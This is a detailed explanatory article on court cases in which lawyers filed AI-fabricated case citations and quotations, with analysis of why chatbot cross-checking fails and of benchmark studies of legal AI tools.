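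The July response contained a new error. Feldman attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from a law firm's web article about *Mata*. He testified that he had used NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user gives it, but only to check that the text he had written was "correctly referencing the information that I had". Failla found this extremely hard to believe. The response included a passage about scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal, while a letter Feldman filed three days later began with a run-on sentence nine lines long. She concluded that AI had generated the quotation from the start.

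Even if his account were true, the check would have been weak. A program that compares a draft with the user's documents can confirm that a quotation appears in one of them, but the lawyer still has to notice that the document is an article about the judgment rather than the judgment itself.

In August, while the hearing was pending, Feldman filed a proposed reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC, 908 F.3d 49". That page is in an appeals court's decision upholding a criminal conviction. He had meant to cite a different *Himmelstein*, from New York's highest court, which he and other lawyers in the dispute had cited correctly before.

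Feldman defended the citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search for "himmelstein consumer". The third result was a real case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC*, and he argued that this proved beyond question that his citation existed. But the real case is at 931 F. Supp. 2d 48, in a series of lower-court reports, and it concerns credit reporting, which was unrelated to his argument. He had confirmed only that a case with a similar name existed. Such matches are easy to find for invented cases because language models build them from common names. Looking up the volume and page number would have shown that the citation was fake.

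He told Failla that he had checked this brief differently, by listing the cases in a spreadsheet and downloading each one from the federal courts' filing system. He had skipped *Himmelstein* because he already had a copy. He said he was checking that each citation was correct, not reviewing the "substance" of the cases. Failla concluded that AI had produced the *Himmelstein* citation too and that he had failed to verify it.

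### The default judgment

On 5 February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against it, leaving the amount of damages for later. The company therefore lost without a decision on its arguments. American courts reserve this penalty for extreme cases, partly because it falls on the client. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be a malpractice claim against Feldman.

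Failla found subjective bad faith. She concluded that when Feldman wrote the June brief, he knew, or knew it was highly probable, that using AI as he did would produce false citations. She relied heavily on his pattern of filing unchecked citations even after MacMull and the court had warned him.

His AI checks could count for or against him on this point. A lawyer who runs a brief through three programs has made some effort, and may sincerely believe that they would catch any fake. But people check for problems they think might be there, so the checks are also evidence that he knew about the risk. His June email, in which he wrote that his tools could not verify Westlaw citations, looks even worse. Failla read it as showing that he knew the tools' shortcomings when he relied on them. That reading is open to some doubt, because he wrote the email after MacMull had caught him and may have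 learned his tools' limits only then.

Failla did not need to determine what Feldman believed about the checkers to find bad faith. She wrote that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were entirely true, because he cited cases without reading them. *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 decision of the federal appeals court above hers, requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that those authorities exist.

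Failla later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. She said he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

### JNE24: Claude's work, validated by Copilot

A week before Feldman's hearing, Judge Arran Gerrard of Australia's Federal Circuit and Family Court ruled in *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* on a lawyer who had used one chatbot to check another. Gerrard withheld the lawyer's name. As Neilson (2025) reports in *'Legal principles are not slogans'*, the lawyer's submissions had four bad citations, some to cases that nobody could identify and others to cases that did not seem to match the principles he cited them for.

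The lawyer first told the court that he had found the cases through the internet, books and articles and "must have made a mistake in applying them". Gerrard was not satisfied. In a later affidavit, which The Guardian quotes, the lawyer said he had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude "as a research tool to identify potentially relevant authorities" and to improve his arguments, and had then used Microsoft's Copilot to validate the submissions.

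*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review of Australian and overseas cases by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, quotes more of the affidavit. The lawyer wrote that he had "developed an overconfidence in relying on AI Tools" and had wrongly assumed that their output would be "inherently reliable". This assumption led him to "neglect independently verifying all citations through established legal databases".

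These statements are not fully consistent, because someone who thought Claude's output was inherently reliable would have no need to validate it. Perhaps he thought one chatbot could make mistakes but two would not agree on the same mistake. Or he might have meant something looser by "validate", such as asking Copilot whether the submissions read well and made sense. His exact prompts would settle this, as Schwartz's did for part of *Mata*, but the published accounts do not include them.

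The affidavit is more believable than his first story because it is more embarrassing and because he volunteers that he used Copilot, which makes his method look worse to anyone who knows how these programs work. But he swore it after the court had rejected his first explanation, and overconfidence is fairly comfortable to admit because he can concede that he was careless without conceding that he had doubts.

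Gerrard accepted the lawyer's apology but ordered him to pay A$8,371.30 of the other side's costs personally and referred him to the regulator in Western Australia. The lawyer also refunded his client in full.

The lawyer said he now understood that he should have verified the accuracy of the citations. This troubled Gerrard, who thought the lawyer still did not fully grasp what the job required. "It is not sufficient to simply check that the cases cited were not fictitious", he wrote. A lawyer also has to check that each case supports the principle, that no higher court has since overturned or distinguished it (held that its reasoning does not apply because the facts differ), and that it is relevant to the facts of the client's case.

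This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a better citation checker will be enough. Checking that a cited source exists is the easiest of these steps to automate, and a lawyer who sees a row of green ticks may think the other steps are done too.

### Asking the same chatbot before filing

The clearest example of this belief would be a lawyer who asked a chatbot whether the cases it had supplied were real, and filed them because it said yes. A well-documented example is hard to find. People usually cite Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT about "Varghese", but he later swore that it happened after both of his filings. Feldman's final pass "through AI" comes closer because it came before the filing, but his testimony, as Failla reports it, does not establish which program he used or whether that program had also written any of the brief.

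Few lawyers may do this, or few may admit it. A lawyer who swears that he asked the same product about its citations before filing also admits that he had doubts early on, a risk Schwartz faced with his first account. A lawyer who used a second product can at least claim to have sought another opinion. Sworn explanations may therefore undercount the practice.

### Why a second model is a weak check

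Lawyers are used to second opinions. A colleague who says a case exists has probably read it or looked it up, and two colleagues who say so are better evidence than one. A second language model differs from a colleague in three ways that matter for checking citations.

A chatbot asked to check a citation may be answering from its training alone, with no access to case records. Even if it has web search, the user can't assume that it looked the case up.

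The second model is also given the same plausible text as the lawyer. Feldman's fake *Himmelstein* citation has plausible parties, a real series of reports, and a court that fits the location of one of the parties. Nothing in its wording shows that it is fake. To find that out, a model has to retrieve page 49 of volume 908.

Finally, the two models' errors may be correlated, meaning that if one accepts a fake, the other is more likely than usual to accept it too. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they tend to recall the same famous decisions and miss the same obscure ones. A model answering from memory may be unable to distinguish an obscure real case from a well-made fake. It would then reject many real cases if it were strict, or pass many fakes if it were lenient.

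Asking the same model again is probably the worst way to check a citation. If the user asks in the same conversation, the invented case is part of the text the model is continuing, and a confirmation fits that text well.

How much each extra AI checker helps depends heavily on whether the checkers tend to miss the same fakes. As a made-up example, suppose a lawyer has 100 fake citations and several checkers, each of which misses 20% of fakes on average. If the misses are independent, about 20 fakes get past the first checker, four get past the second, and fewer than one gets past a third.

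Suppose instead that 20 of the fakes are very convincing and the other 80 are clumsy. Every checker misses 90% of the convincing ones and 2.5% of the clumsy ones. Each still misses 20 fakes on average, 18 convincing and two clumsy, so a test of any single checker would give the same result as before. But the second checker catches only about four of the 20 that the first missed.

| Checkers used | Fakes left, independent misses | Fakes left, correlated misses |
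|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | about 16 |
| Three | 0.8 | about 15 |

*Illustrative figures, not measurements.*

For two checkers with the same miss rate p, the chance that both miss a given fake is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At zero correlation this is p², or 4% in the example. At a correlation of 1 it is p, or 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. The example's mix of convincing and clumsy fakes gives a correlation of about 0.77. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave 12 fakes, three times as many as if the misses were independent.

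The same arithmetic can be used to test Feldman's account. If he ran three independent and equally good checks on all 60 citations and removed every fake they caught, each check would have had to miss about 62% of the fakes for 14 to survive, even if all 60 were fake at the start. If fewer were fake, each check would have had to miss an even larger share. It is much more likely that the checks tended to miss the same fakes, did not look for nonexistent cases, added some errors of their own, or did not happen as he described. Failla's findings do not establish which of these explanations is correct.

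An AI program can be a good checker if it looks up each citation in a record of real decisions and shows the user what it found. Its answer then depends on the record, which is not subject to the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. So a lawyer choosing a checker should ask what it compares citations with. That matters much more than how many different AI products are used. Even a perfect check that cases exist would have passed the eight real cases in Feldman's June brief that did not contain the words he quoted. To catch those, somebody had to open the decisions and look for the quotations.

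## Wadsworth and Hussein: trust in tools sold for legal work

A buyer can't tell from the label "legal AI" whether software looks up cases before it writes about them, because the label only means that the product is for lawyers. Some lawyers who know that ChatGPT invents cases still think that software made for lawyers does not. This is reasonable, since lawyers have relied on legal publishers' case reports for generations and much of the guidance that followed *Mata* warned about public chatbots. Feldman had a similar idea when he complained that AI tools for legal research ought to reach the necessary databases.

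### What Ayala asked his firm's platform to do

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a family sued Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes in Wyoming's federal court over a fire. Their lead lawyer, Rudwin Ayala, worked for Morgan & Morgan, a large national firm. On 22 January 2025 he filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to exclude certain evidence before trial begins. The motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist.

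According to Judge Kelly Rankin's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), Ayala wrote a draft himself and uploaded it to MX2.law, an AI platform that his firm had apparently launched for its own staff. He then gave it these instructions, among others:

- "add to this Motion in Limine Federal Case law from Wyoming" on the requirements for such motions
- "add more case law regarding motions in limine"
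- add a paragraph arguing that nobody may suggest a discarded cigarette started the fire, and "Include case law from federal court in Wyoming"

Ayala told the court that he had never used AI in this way before.

His second instruction is much like Schwartz's "show me more cases", but Schwartz wanted decisions on an obscure point, where there may have been none to find. Judges rule on motions in limine all the time, so a program with access to Wyoming's federal decisions should have returned plenty of real ones. The eight fakes suggest that MX2.law was not looking up cases at all, at least for these requests, though Rankin's order does not describe how the platform worked.

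Judge Rankin penalised lawyers for trusting MX2.law, but he described it in words that make their trust seem natural. He calls it an "in-house database" and Ayala's instructions "search inquiries", and he writes that a hallucination occurs when "an AI database generates fake sources of information". A database returns stored records, so it cannot generate fake sources.

### What Ayala assumed

The most specific evidence of what Ayala believed comes second-hand, from his supervisor. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Morgan (2025) swore that Ayala had misunderstood the platform and thought it was "fully capable of researching and drafting briefs". Both men had reasons to describe it this way, since a misunderstanding is easier to forgive than a shortcut, and it places the fault in how Ayala used the product rather than in the product itself, which belonged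 to the firm.

There is also some evidence against it. The firm had trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the platform in November 2024, about two months before he filed, and Rankin accepted that the training told staff not to use the platform as Ayala did. But people sometimes go through software training without changing their minds about the software.

Other facts make it more plausible that Ayala held this belief. Rankin noticed that Ayala's other filings cited real cases, many with Westlaw's reference numbers, so he apparently had access to Westlaw. Unlike Schwartz, who turned to ChatGPT because his alternatives were poor, Ayala had a good alternative, and his choice of MX2.law makes more sense if he thought it did the same job. Furman's argument about Cohen also applies, because a litigator with 15 years' experience would expect Walmart's lawyers to look up his cases.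 However, Ayala may have been in a hurry and had no definite belief about the platform.

Walmart's lawyers suspected ChatGPT and filed a screenshot in which it identified one of the fake cases. Rankin gave this little weight because ChatGPT might only have been responding to what the lawyers had typed. He accepted the plaintiffs' lawyers' statement that they had used MX2.law. That statement is better supported than such statements usually are, because the platform's owner agreed. In *Plaintiffs’ Response to Court’s Order to Show Cause* (2025), Morgan wrote that "Our internal artificial intelligence platform" had hallucinated the cases, and it is hard to see what the firm could gain by falsely blaming its own software.

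### How Rankin divided the blame

The motions carried the electronic signatures of Ayala, Morgan and Taly Goody, the local lawyer who had sponsored the two men for permission to appear in Wyoming. Morgan's only part in the drafting was to suggest leaving out the phrase "smoking shed", and Goody had no part in it. Neither saw the motions before Ayala filed them.

Rankin held that all three had violated Rule 11, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. The appeals court whose rulings bind him does not require subjective bad faith, so Ayala's belief about the platform was not a defence. Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each.

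In setting Ayala's fine, Rankin considered how many of the cases were fake, Ayala's apparent access to proper research tools, and how long lawyers had been warned about AI hallucinations. He gave Ayala credit for honesty. The lawyers had withdrawn the motions the day after the order to show cause and never claimed that the cases were real. However, they had missed a warning from the defence a week earlier.

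Rankin also thought that Morgan or Goody could have spotted the fakes by reading the motions. None of the citations pointed to a particular page within a decision. The citations of unpublished cases gave only the court and the year. They should have given the full date, which appears automatically when a lawyer copies a reference from Westlaw or Lexis.

The judge took no action against the firm, which had trained its staff and, after his order, added a notice that users must accept before each session. Morgan declared that if he had known about the AI he would have "required a full verification of the arguments and citations". If that is true, two lawyers at the same firm had opposite views of the same product, though Morgan described his view after the fakes were discovered.

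### Hussein and Visto.ai

In *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration case, the family's lawyer relied on Visto.ai, which McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court* describes as a research tool designed for Canadian immigration and refugee practitioners. When he asked the Federal Court to admit new evidence and extend a deadline, the court could not find some of the decisions he cited and directed him to file copies. It issued four directions before he disclosed that he had used AI. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* reports that two of the cases did not exist and a third was real but did not support his point.

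Associate Judge Catharine Moore called generative AI "a perfectly valid tool for counsel". She was much more troubled by the delay, which, as Bennett Jones quotes her, "amounts to an attempt to mislead the Court". In June 2025 she ordered the lawyer to pay C$100 personally. Her costs order, *Hussein v. Minister of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship* (2025), records his explanation that he had relied on Visto.ai in good faith without checking the references himself, that his client had given instructions late, and that he was working without pay. Moore thought the main problem was that he had not declared his use of AI. The court requires that declaration in the first paragraph of a document. She kept the amount low partly because the government's lawyers had stayed silent throughout.

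A lawyer can rely on a product "in good faith" with several different ideas of what it does. The lawyer who used Visto.ai may have thought that it searched a database, or that somebody at the company had checked its answers, or he may not have thought about it. His later conduct is easier to interpret, because a lawyer who believes his cases are real will get copies when he has to produce them, and this one would have found that two were missing. Trust in Visto.ai can't explain his silence through the later directions, though that silence doesn't prove that he had doubts when he filed.

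The only evidence that the lawyer used Visto.ai is his own statement. Moore accepted it, and her costs order mentions no record of his prompts and no statement from the company. A lawyer who had used ChatGPT would have a reason to name a specialist product instead, because relying on one looks more sensible. Nothing in the order suggests that he did this.

### An AI feature inside LEAP

The same belief may be even easier to hold when the AI is a feature of software that a law office already uses every day. In July 2024 an Australian family court judge, Amanda Humphreys, asked a Melbourne solicitor for a list of earlier decisions. Neither she nor her associates could identify the cases he gave her, according to Practice Source's *Melbourne lawyer referred to complaints body after AI generated made-up case citations*. The court refers to him by the pseudonym "Mr Dayal".

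He told Humphreys that he had prepared the list with an AI tool "incorporated in the legal practice management software he subscribes to", according to the judgment quoted in barnoldlaw's *No, Just No* (2024). That software was LEAP, and Legal IT Insider's *Australian lawyer reported to regulator for filing fake Gen AI cases* identifies the tool as its assistant LawY. He admitted he had not checked the results. Practice management software typically handles client files, documents and billing, and a solicitor who finds it reliable for those tasks might well trust an AI feature in the same program just as much.

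Humphreys referred Dayal to the regulator. In August 2025 the regulator barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money, and limited him to supervised work as an employee (Victorian Legal Services Board, *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter*, 2025).

In England, a lawyer named Newton gave a similar explanation in *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), telling the court that a document with fictitious cases came from a feature built into LEAP. In both countries, the attribution to LEAP comes from the lawyer who was in trouble. LEAP has discussed *Dayal* on its website as an example of a lawyer presenting unverified material.

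### The lawyer who blamed Westlaw

Louisiana lawyer Laci Hamilton's well-known explanation should not count as an example of this belief. In June 2025, she cited three cases that did not support her request to move a lawsuit to another court. When the other side called the citations suspicious, she replied that she had "mistakenly verified" them using Westlaw Precision, "an AI-assisted research tool, rather than Westlaw's standalone legal database". 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* lists her reply under a heading with the words "blames Westlaw".

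The explanation sounds plausible. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) describes a Westlaw Precision feature, AI-Assisted Research, that writes answers with links to Westlaw's sources. So a lawyer could truthfully say she had used Westlaw Precision without making clear whether she had looked up a decision or read a generated answer.

But Hamilton's account proved false within ten days, as Judge Susie Morgan's *Nora v. M &amp; A Transport, Inc* (2025) describes. Morgan ordered her to file the research history that had produced the three citations. Hamilton filed a history without them and explained that another lawyer at her firm had emailed her the cases. That lawyer had since been suspended from practice. Under oath on 24 July, Hamilton said she had "assumed" that the citations came from Westlaw because she did all her own research there. She had not checked her history before giving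 the court that account, and she agreed that Westlaw had not generated the citations.

The citations also make the original story hard to believe. Hamilton cited *Gallagher v. Wilton Enterprises* at 962 F. Supp. 1162, where a different case is printed. The real *Gallagher* is at 962 F.2d 120, so the fake citation has the right name and volume number but the wrong series, a mistake that ChatGPT made twice in *Mata*. Anyone who typed the citation into Westlaw would have seen the wrong case. Judge Morgan fined Hamilton $1,000 and referred her for discipline, partly for misstating where the cases came from.

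Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, investigated similar suspicions in a 2025 California case and found no evidence that Westlaw or CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant, had produced the fabricated citations (Thomson Reuters, 2025).

A Washington lawyer quoted by 404 Media describes the belief much better. After twenty years on Westlaw, the lawyer began using Lexis's AI product, Protégé, "as a natural language search engine" and "never had a problem" until a brief turned out to contain a nonexistent case. Cohen had reached the same conclusion about Bard after a similar run of good results. The lawyer admitted ignoring a warning from Lexis. But the brief had also gone through two AI editing programs, so it is unclear which product added the case.

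### "Hallucination-free"

The big legal publishers advertised legal AI as safe when they introduced these products in 2023 and 2024, so lawyers did not come up with the idea on their own. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, wrote that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes from documents that a search has fetched, cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

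In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues collected these claims and tested them that spring. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products: Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on guides by the company's editors. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not choose the ones that made the products look worst.

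Eighty of the questions were general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the place or date, for example because a court had overruled an earlier decision. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise that the tool should have corrected. The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. They called an answer incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources.

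| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

*Figures from Magesh and colleagues, rounded.*

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of them, so retrieval did help. But these figures count every answer with at least one false statement, not just answers that invented cases. That put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis. Many of the questions were also meant to expose weaknesses, so the rates in a lawyer's ordinary work could be lower.

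Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results. In a reply that Practice Source reposted, Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters thanked the team and agreed with "the spirit of the research".

The advertising has since become more careful. With the second version of its tool in 2024, LexisNexis wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The word "linked" limits the promise to a link leading to a real document, which is much less than most lawyers would take "hallucination-free" to mean. Thomson Reuters conceded in 2025 that no AI system is "entirely free from the possibility of inaccuracies". More recently, in *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom*, it has advertised "95%+ accuracy rates" for tools built on curated legal databases.

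### Why a real case can still be the wrong one

Retrieval makes fabricated citations less likely, and a publisher can also use ordinary software to check each citation in an answer against the publisher's database and remove any not found there. These two measures should stop nearly all fabricated citations, although Magesh and colleagues mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025.

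No such lookup exists for whether a case supports a sentence, and the process can go wrong before the model writes anything. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case with a party named Luther. The search had probably matched the name. The model then attributed the opinion to Wilgarten.

The model may also misread a decision that the search correctly found. Judges usually set out the losing side's arguments and the lower court's ruling before giving their own, and the model can mistake either for the court's ruling. Westlaw's tool produced an answer that credited a court with recognising players' rights to property they created in an online game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

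Overruled law is a particular problem for these tools. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. A court that overturns a rule has to discuss it at length, so a search for the rule is quite likely to find that court's decision.

Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A lawyer who clicks the link will find a real decision on roughly the right subject, and has to read it to find the problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that legal AI should be scored on whether the cited authority supports the claim, given the court, the date and the stage of the case.

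### Newer measurements

The products have changed since 2024, and the most recent tests measure somewhat different things. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the Westlaw and Lexis tools for surveying state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, while answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

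The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions it should have found, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis's tool found only 29%. In another example of misgrounding, Westlaw's tool answered that Alaska had a certain power to recover overpaid food benefits and cited real but unrelated sections of law.

These scores may be a little unfair to the publishers. The answer key came from US Department of Labor lawyers, who had missed some provisions. When the researchers corrected for this, the accuracy of a tool some of them had helped develop rose from 83% to 92%, but they did not correct the commercial tools' scores. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to give it less background. Surveying fifty states' statutes is also a different task from finding cases for a brief, so the results do not directly contradict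 the 95% that Thomson Reuters advertises.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built by researchers on the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. The best combined a keyword search with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. About 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection contained at least one claim that the sources did not support. For the worst systems, which used a small open model, the share was close to half. Most of the faulty answers had only one unsupported claim.

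The search method made a large difference, but its effect varied by model. Replacing keyword search with one that matches by meaning raised GPT-5's rate on data protection from 20% to 36% but lowered the older GPT-4's from 31% to 20%. So a lawyer can't judge a product's reliability from knowing that it uses retrieval, or even which model it runs on.

### Real cases, invented quotations

An appeals court has since dealt with a brief that contained the errors one would expect from these tests. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer, Steven Howe, was appealing a client's sentence for drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft that Howe then worked on for six hours. He had practised for 40 years but had never used CoCounsel for an appeal.

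Every case the judges questioned was real, but three quotations in the brief did not appear in the sources it cited, and the judges could not find similar words anywhere else. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In another cited case, the defendant had conceded the point that Howe was disputing.

The evidence linking false quotations to a major publisher's product is stronger here than in any of the other proceedings. The judges suspected CoCounsel before Howe had explained anything, because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Howe then confirmed their suspicion and agreed that AI had produced the false quotations.

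The judges removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They held that citing real cases did not excuse him. Howe had told them that he was "not familiar" with CoCounsel, and they replied that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They cited Magesh and colleagues for that point.

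## Noland and a New Mexico appeal: chatbots asked only to edit or summarise

A lawyer who asks a chatbot to polish a draft or shorten a transcript may assume that everything in the result comes from the text they supplied, whereas one who asks for cases knows that the chatbot will supply them. The assumption is natural, because a spellchecker doesn't add paragraphs and a colleague who tidies up a brief doesn't normally add new quotations without mentioning it.

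Even Levy, a member of the New Mexico Supreme Court's committee on AI and the courts, called AI a tool "like spellcheck" (KANW, 2026). Levy was arguing that lawyers need to know each judge's rules, not explaining how the software works. But unlike a spellchecker, a language model can invent material when asked only to edit or summarise, as it did for the people in this section.

### The "enhanced" briefs in Noland

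Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent in Los Angeles, sued the owners of two properties over pay she said they owed her. The trial judge ruled against her without a trial, and her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal described the appeal as unremarkable except for its quotations. Of the 23 quotations from court decisions in Mostafavi's opening brief, 21 were fabricated. His reply brief contained many more.

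Most of the cases the brief cited were real. It quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on the California statute that limits repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but the decision never mentions that statute or summary judgment. The brief also attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to *Heckert v. MacDonald*, a dispute about a real estate broker and legal fees, but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision. At least one case, "Goldstine v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co.", seems not to exist.

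At oral argument, Mostafavi said he had written the first drafts of the briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run the enhanced versions through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the results before filing them. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* identifies the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok. They were as weak a check as Feldman's had been in *Flycatcher*.

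Mostafavi told the Daily Journal, in *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI 'hallucinations'* (2025), that he had asked ChatGPT "to enhance the writing, the wording" so that the appeal would look more professional. He said he "looked at the format, not the content" of the new version, then turned it into a PDF and filed it. LAist's *LA attorney issued historic fine over ChatGPT fabrications* reports that he did not know ChatGPT would add case citations or make things up.

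Mostafavi checked only the layout because he believed ChatGPT had changed only the wording. If that were so, he would have written the legal content himself and would have little reason to reread it, although a lawyer should still read a brief before filing it.

### Whether Mostafavi only asked for editing

His explanations are inconsistent, however. In his written response to the order to show cause, he said he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues". That sounds like research, or at least asking for authorities to attach to arguments he had already written, which is hard to reconcile with being surprised to find new citations in his brief.

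The quotations give some support to the written response. If Mostafavi had researched the cases and ChatGPT had only improved his sentences, the cases should at least have been about the right subjects. A lawyer who had read *Schimmel* would have had no reason to cite it on summary judgment. Either ChatGPT supplied some of the cases as well as the quotations, or his own draft cited cases he had not read. His original drafts could show which happened, but the judges describe only the finished briefs and his account of how he made them.

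He may also have seen no conflict between the two explanations, since many lawyers think that making a brief look more professional includes giving it better citations. If so, he thought of ChatGPT as an editor that could also find support for a point, which is closer to Schwartz's idea of it as a search engine than to a spellchecker.

The judges accepted that Mostafavi did not know AI could fabricate legal authority, but this did not excuse him. California courts can find an appeal frivolous by an objective test of its legal foundation, and the court's rules separately require a brief to support its points with authority. The judges added that the problem had been in the news for years and that California's State Bar had published guidance on it in November 2023.

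Mostafavi's ignorance is also harder to accept as an early user's mistake than some of the coverage suggests. He must have finished the briefs after July 2023, because neither Gemini nor Grok was available that month. LAist dates the appeal to July 2023, only a month after the decision in *Mata*, but that is when he filed the notice that started it.

### Why the fine was $10,000

Mostafavi called the errors "citation irregularities" and asked to correct the briefs instead of paying a penalty. He argued that his legal points were still sound. The judges disagreed about the law and wrote that it was not their job to find real cases for his arguments. They had spent too much time looking for the fake authority and then researching the issues without his help.

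To set the amount, the court started from an earlier decision that put recent penalties for frivolous appeals at $6,000 to $12,500, based largely on what such an appeal costs the court. Those costs had risen since 2013, but Mostafavi had expressed remorse and said the errors were unintentional, so the court chose what it called a conservative sanction of $10,000. It also ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and sent one to the State Bar.

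The money went to the court, and the judges declined to order a sanction payable to the other side's lawyer, Michael Yadegari, partly because he had not alerted them to the fakes. He told the Daily Journal that he had been too busy writing his own briefs to check the citations. A false quotation attributed to a real case can easily get past a busy opponent, because a quick search will show that the case exists.

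### Why an edit can add a quotation

A spellchecker changes only the words it has marked, and the rest of the document stays as it was because nothing has touched it.

When a user pastes a brief into a chatbot and asks for a better version, the model usually writes the whole brief again, one token at a time, as a continuation of the original and the request. If a sentence comes through unchanged, the model has predicted the same words again with the original there to copy from. Models are very good at this kind of copying, so the new version looks like the old document with a few corrections.

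Asking a model to "enhance" a brief also affects which words are likely. Polished appeal briefs are full of quotations from court decisions, often straight after the name of a case. If a draft mentions *Schimmel* and then paraphrases a rule, a more professional version might well put the rule in quotation marks and attribute it to the court. The model's input includes the lawyer's draft but not the text of *Schimmel*, so the model writes a likely quotation instead of copying a real one.

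A model can also make small copying errors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it has to reproduce a 10,000-word brief and gets each word right 99.99% of the time. On average it will change one word by mistake, and the chance of at least one such change is about 63%. If the lawyer has the model rewrite the brief four times, that chance rises to about 98%. Most such changes would be harmless in ordinary prose, but one wrong digit in a citation sends the reader to a different case.

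Occasional miscopied words cannot explain the 21 long, fluent and helpful quotations in *Noland*. The model added them, and the request for a better brief probably made such additions more likely.

Some editing programs have the model propose particular replacements, which ordinary software then applies, leaving the rest of the file alone. A chatbot user can get some of the same protection by comparing the old and new versions in a word processor, which marks every insertion, as lawyers routinely do with contracts. A comparison would have immediately shown Mostafavi any quotations the chatbot had added to his draft. But people compare versions when they suspect that somebody has changed the substance, and he says he did not suspect this.

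### The placeholders in Kohls v. Ellison

Someone who knows a lot about hallucinations can still make this mistake. In November 2024 Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies technology and misinformation, gave expert evidence for Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. Ellison was defending a state law against deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos or audio) in elections. Hancock's declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

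He gave an unusually precise explanation in a second declaration later that month. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024) reports that he had used Google Scholar and GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to survey the research and compile a list of citations. He then listed his points, typing "[cite]" wherever a reference was still missing, and asked GPT-4o to draft a short paragraph from them. The law firm Dechert (2024) quotes his statement that "[cite]" was "a placeholder to remind" him to add the academic citation later. GPT-4o replaced the placeholders with invented sources, and he did not notice them when he reviewed the paragraphs.

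Hancock meant "[cite]" as a note to himself, but in the text he gave the model, it worked as a request for a citation. A finished academic paragraph has a reference at that spot, so a model writing such a paragraph is likely to put one there. If the prompt does not include a suitable source, the model has to leave the gap, point it out or invent something.

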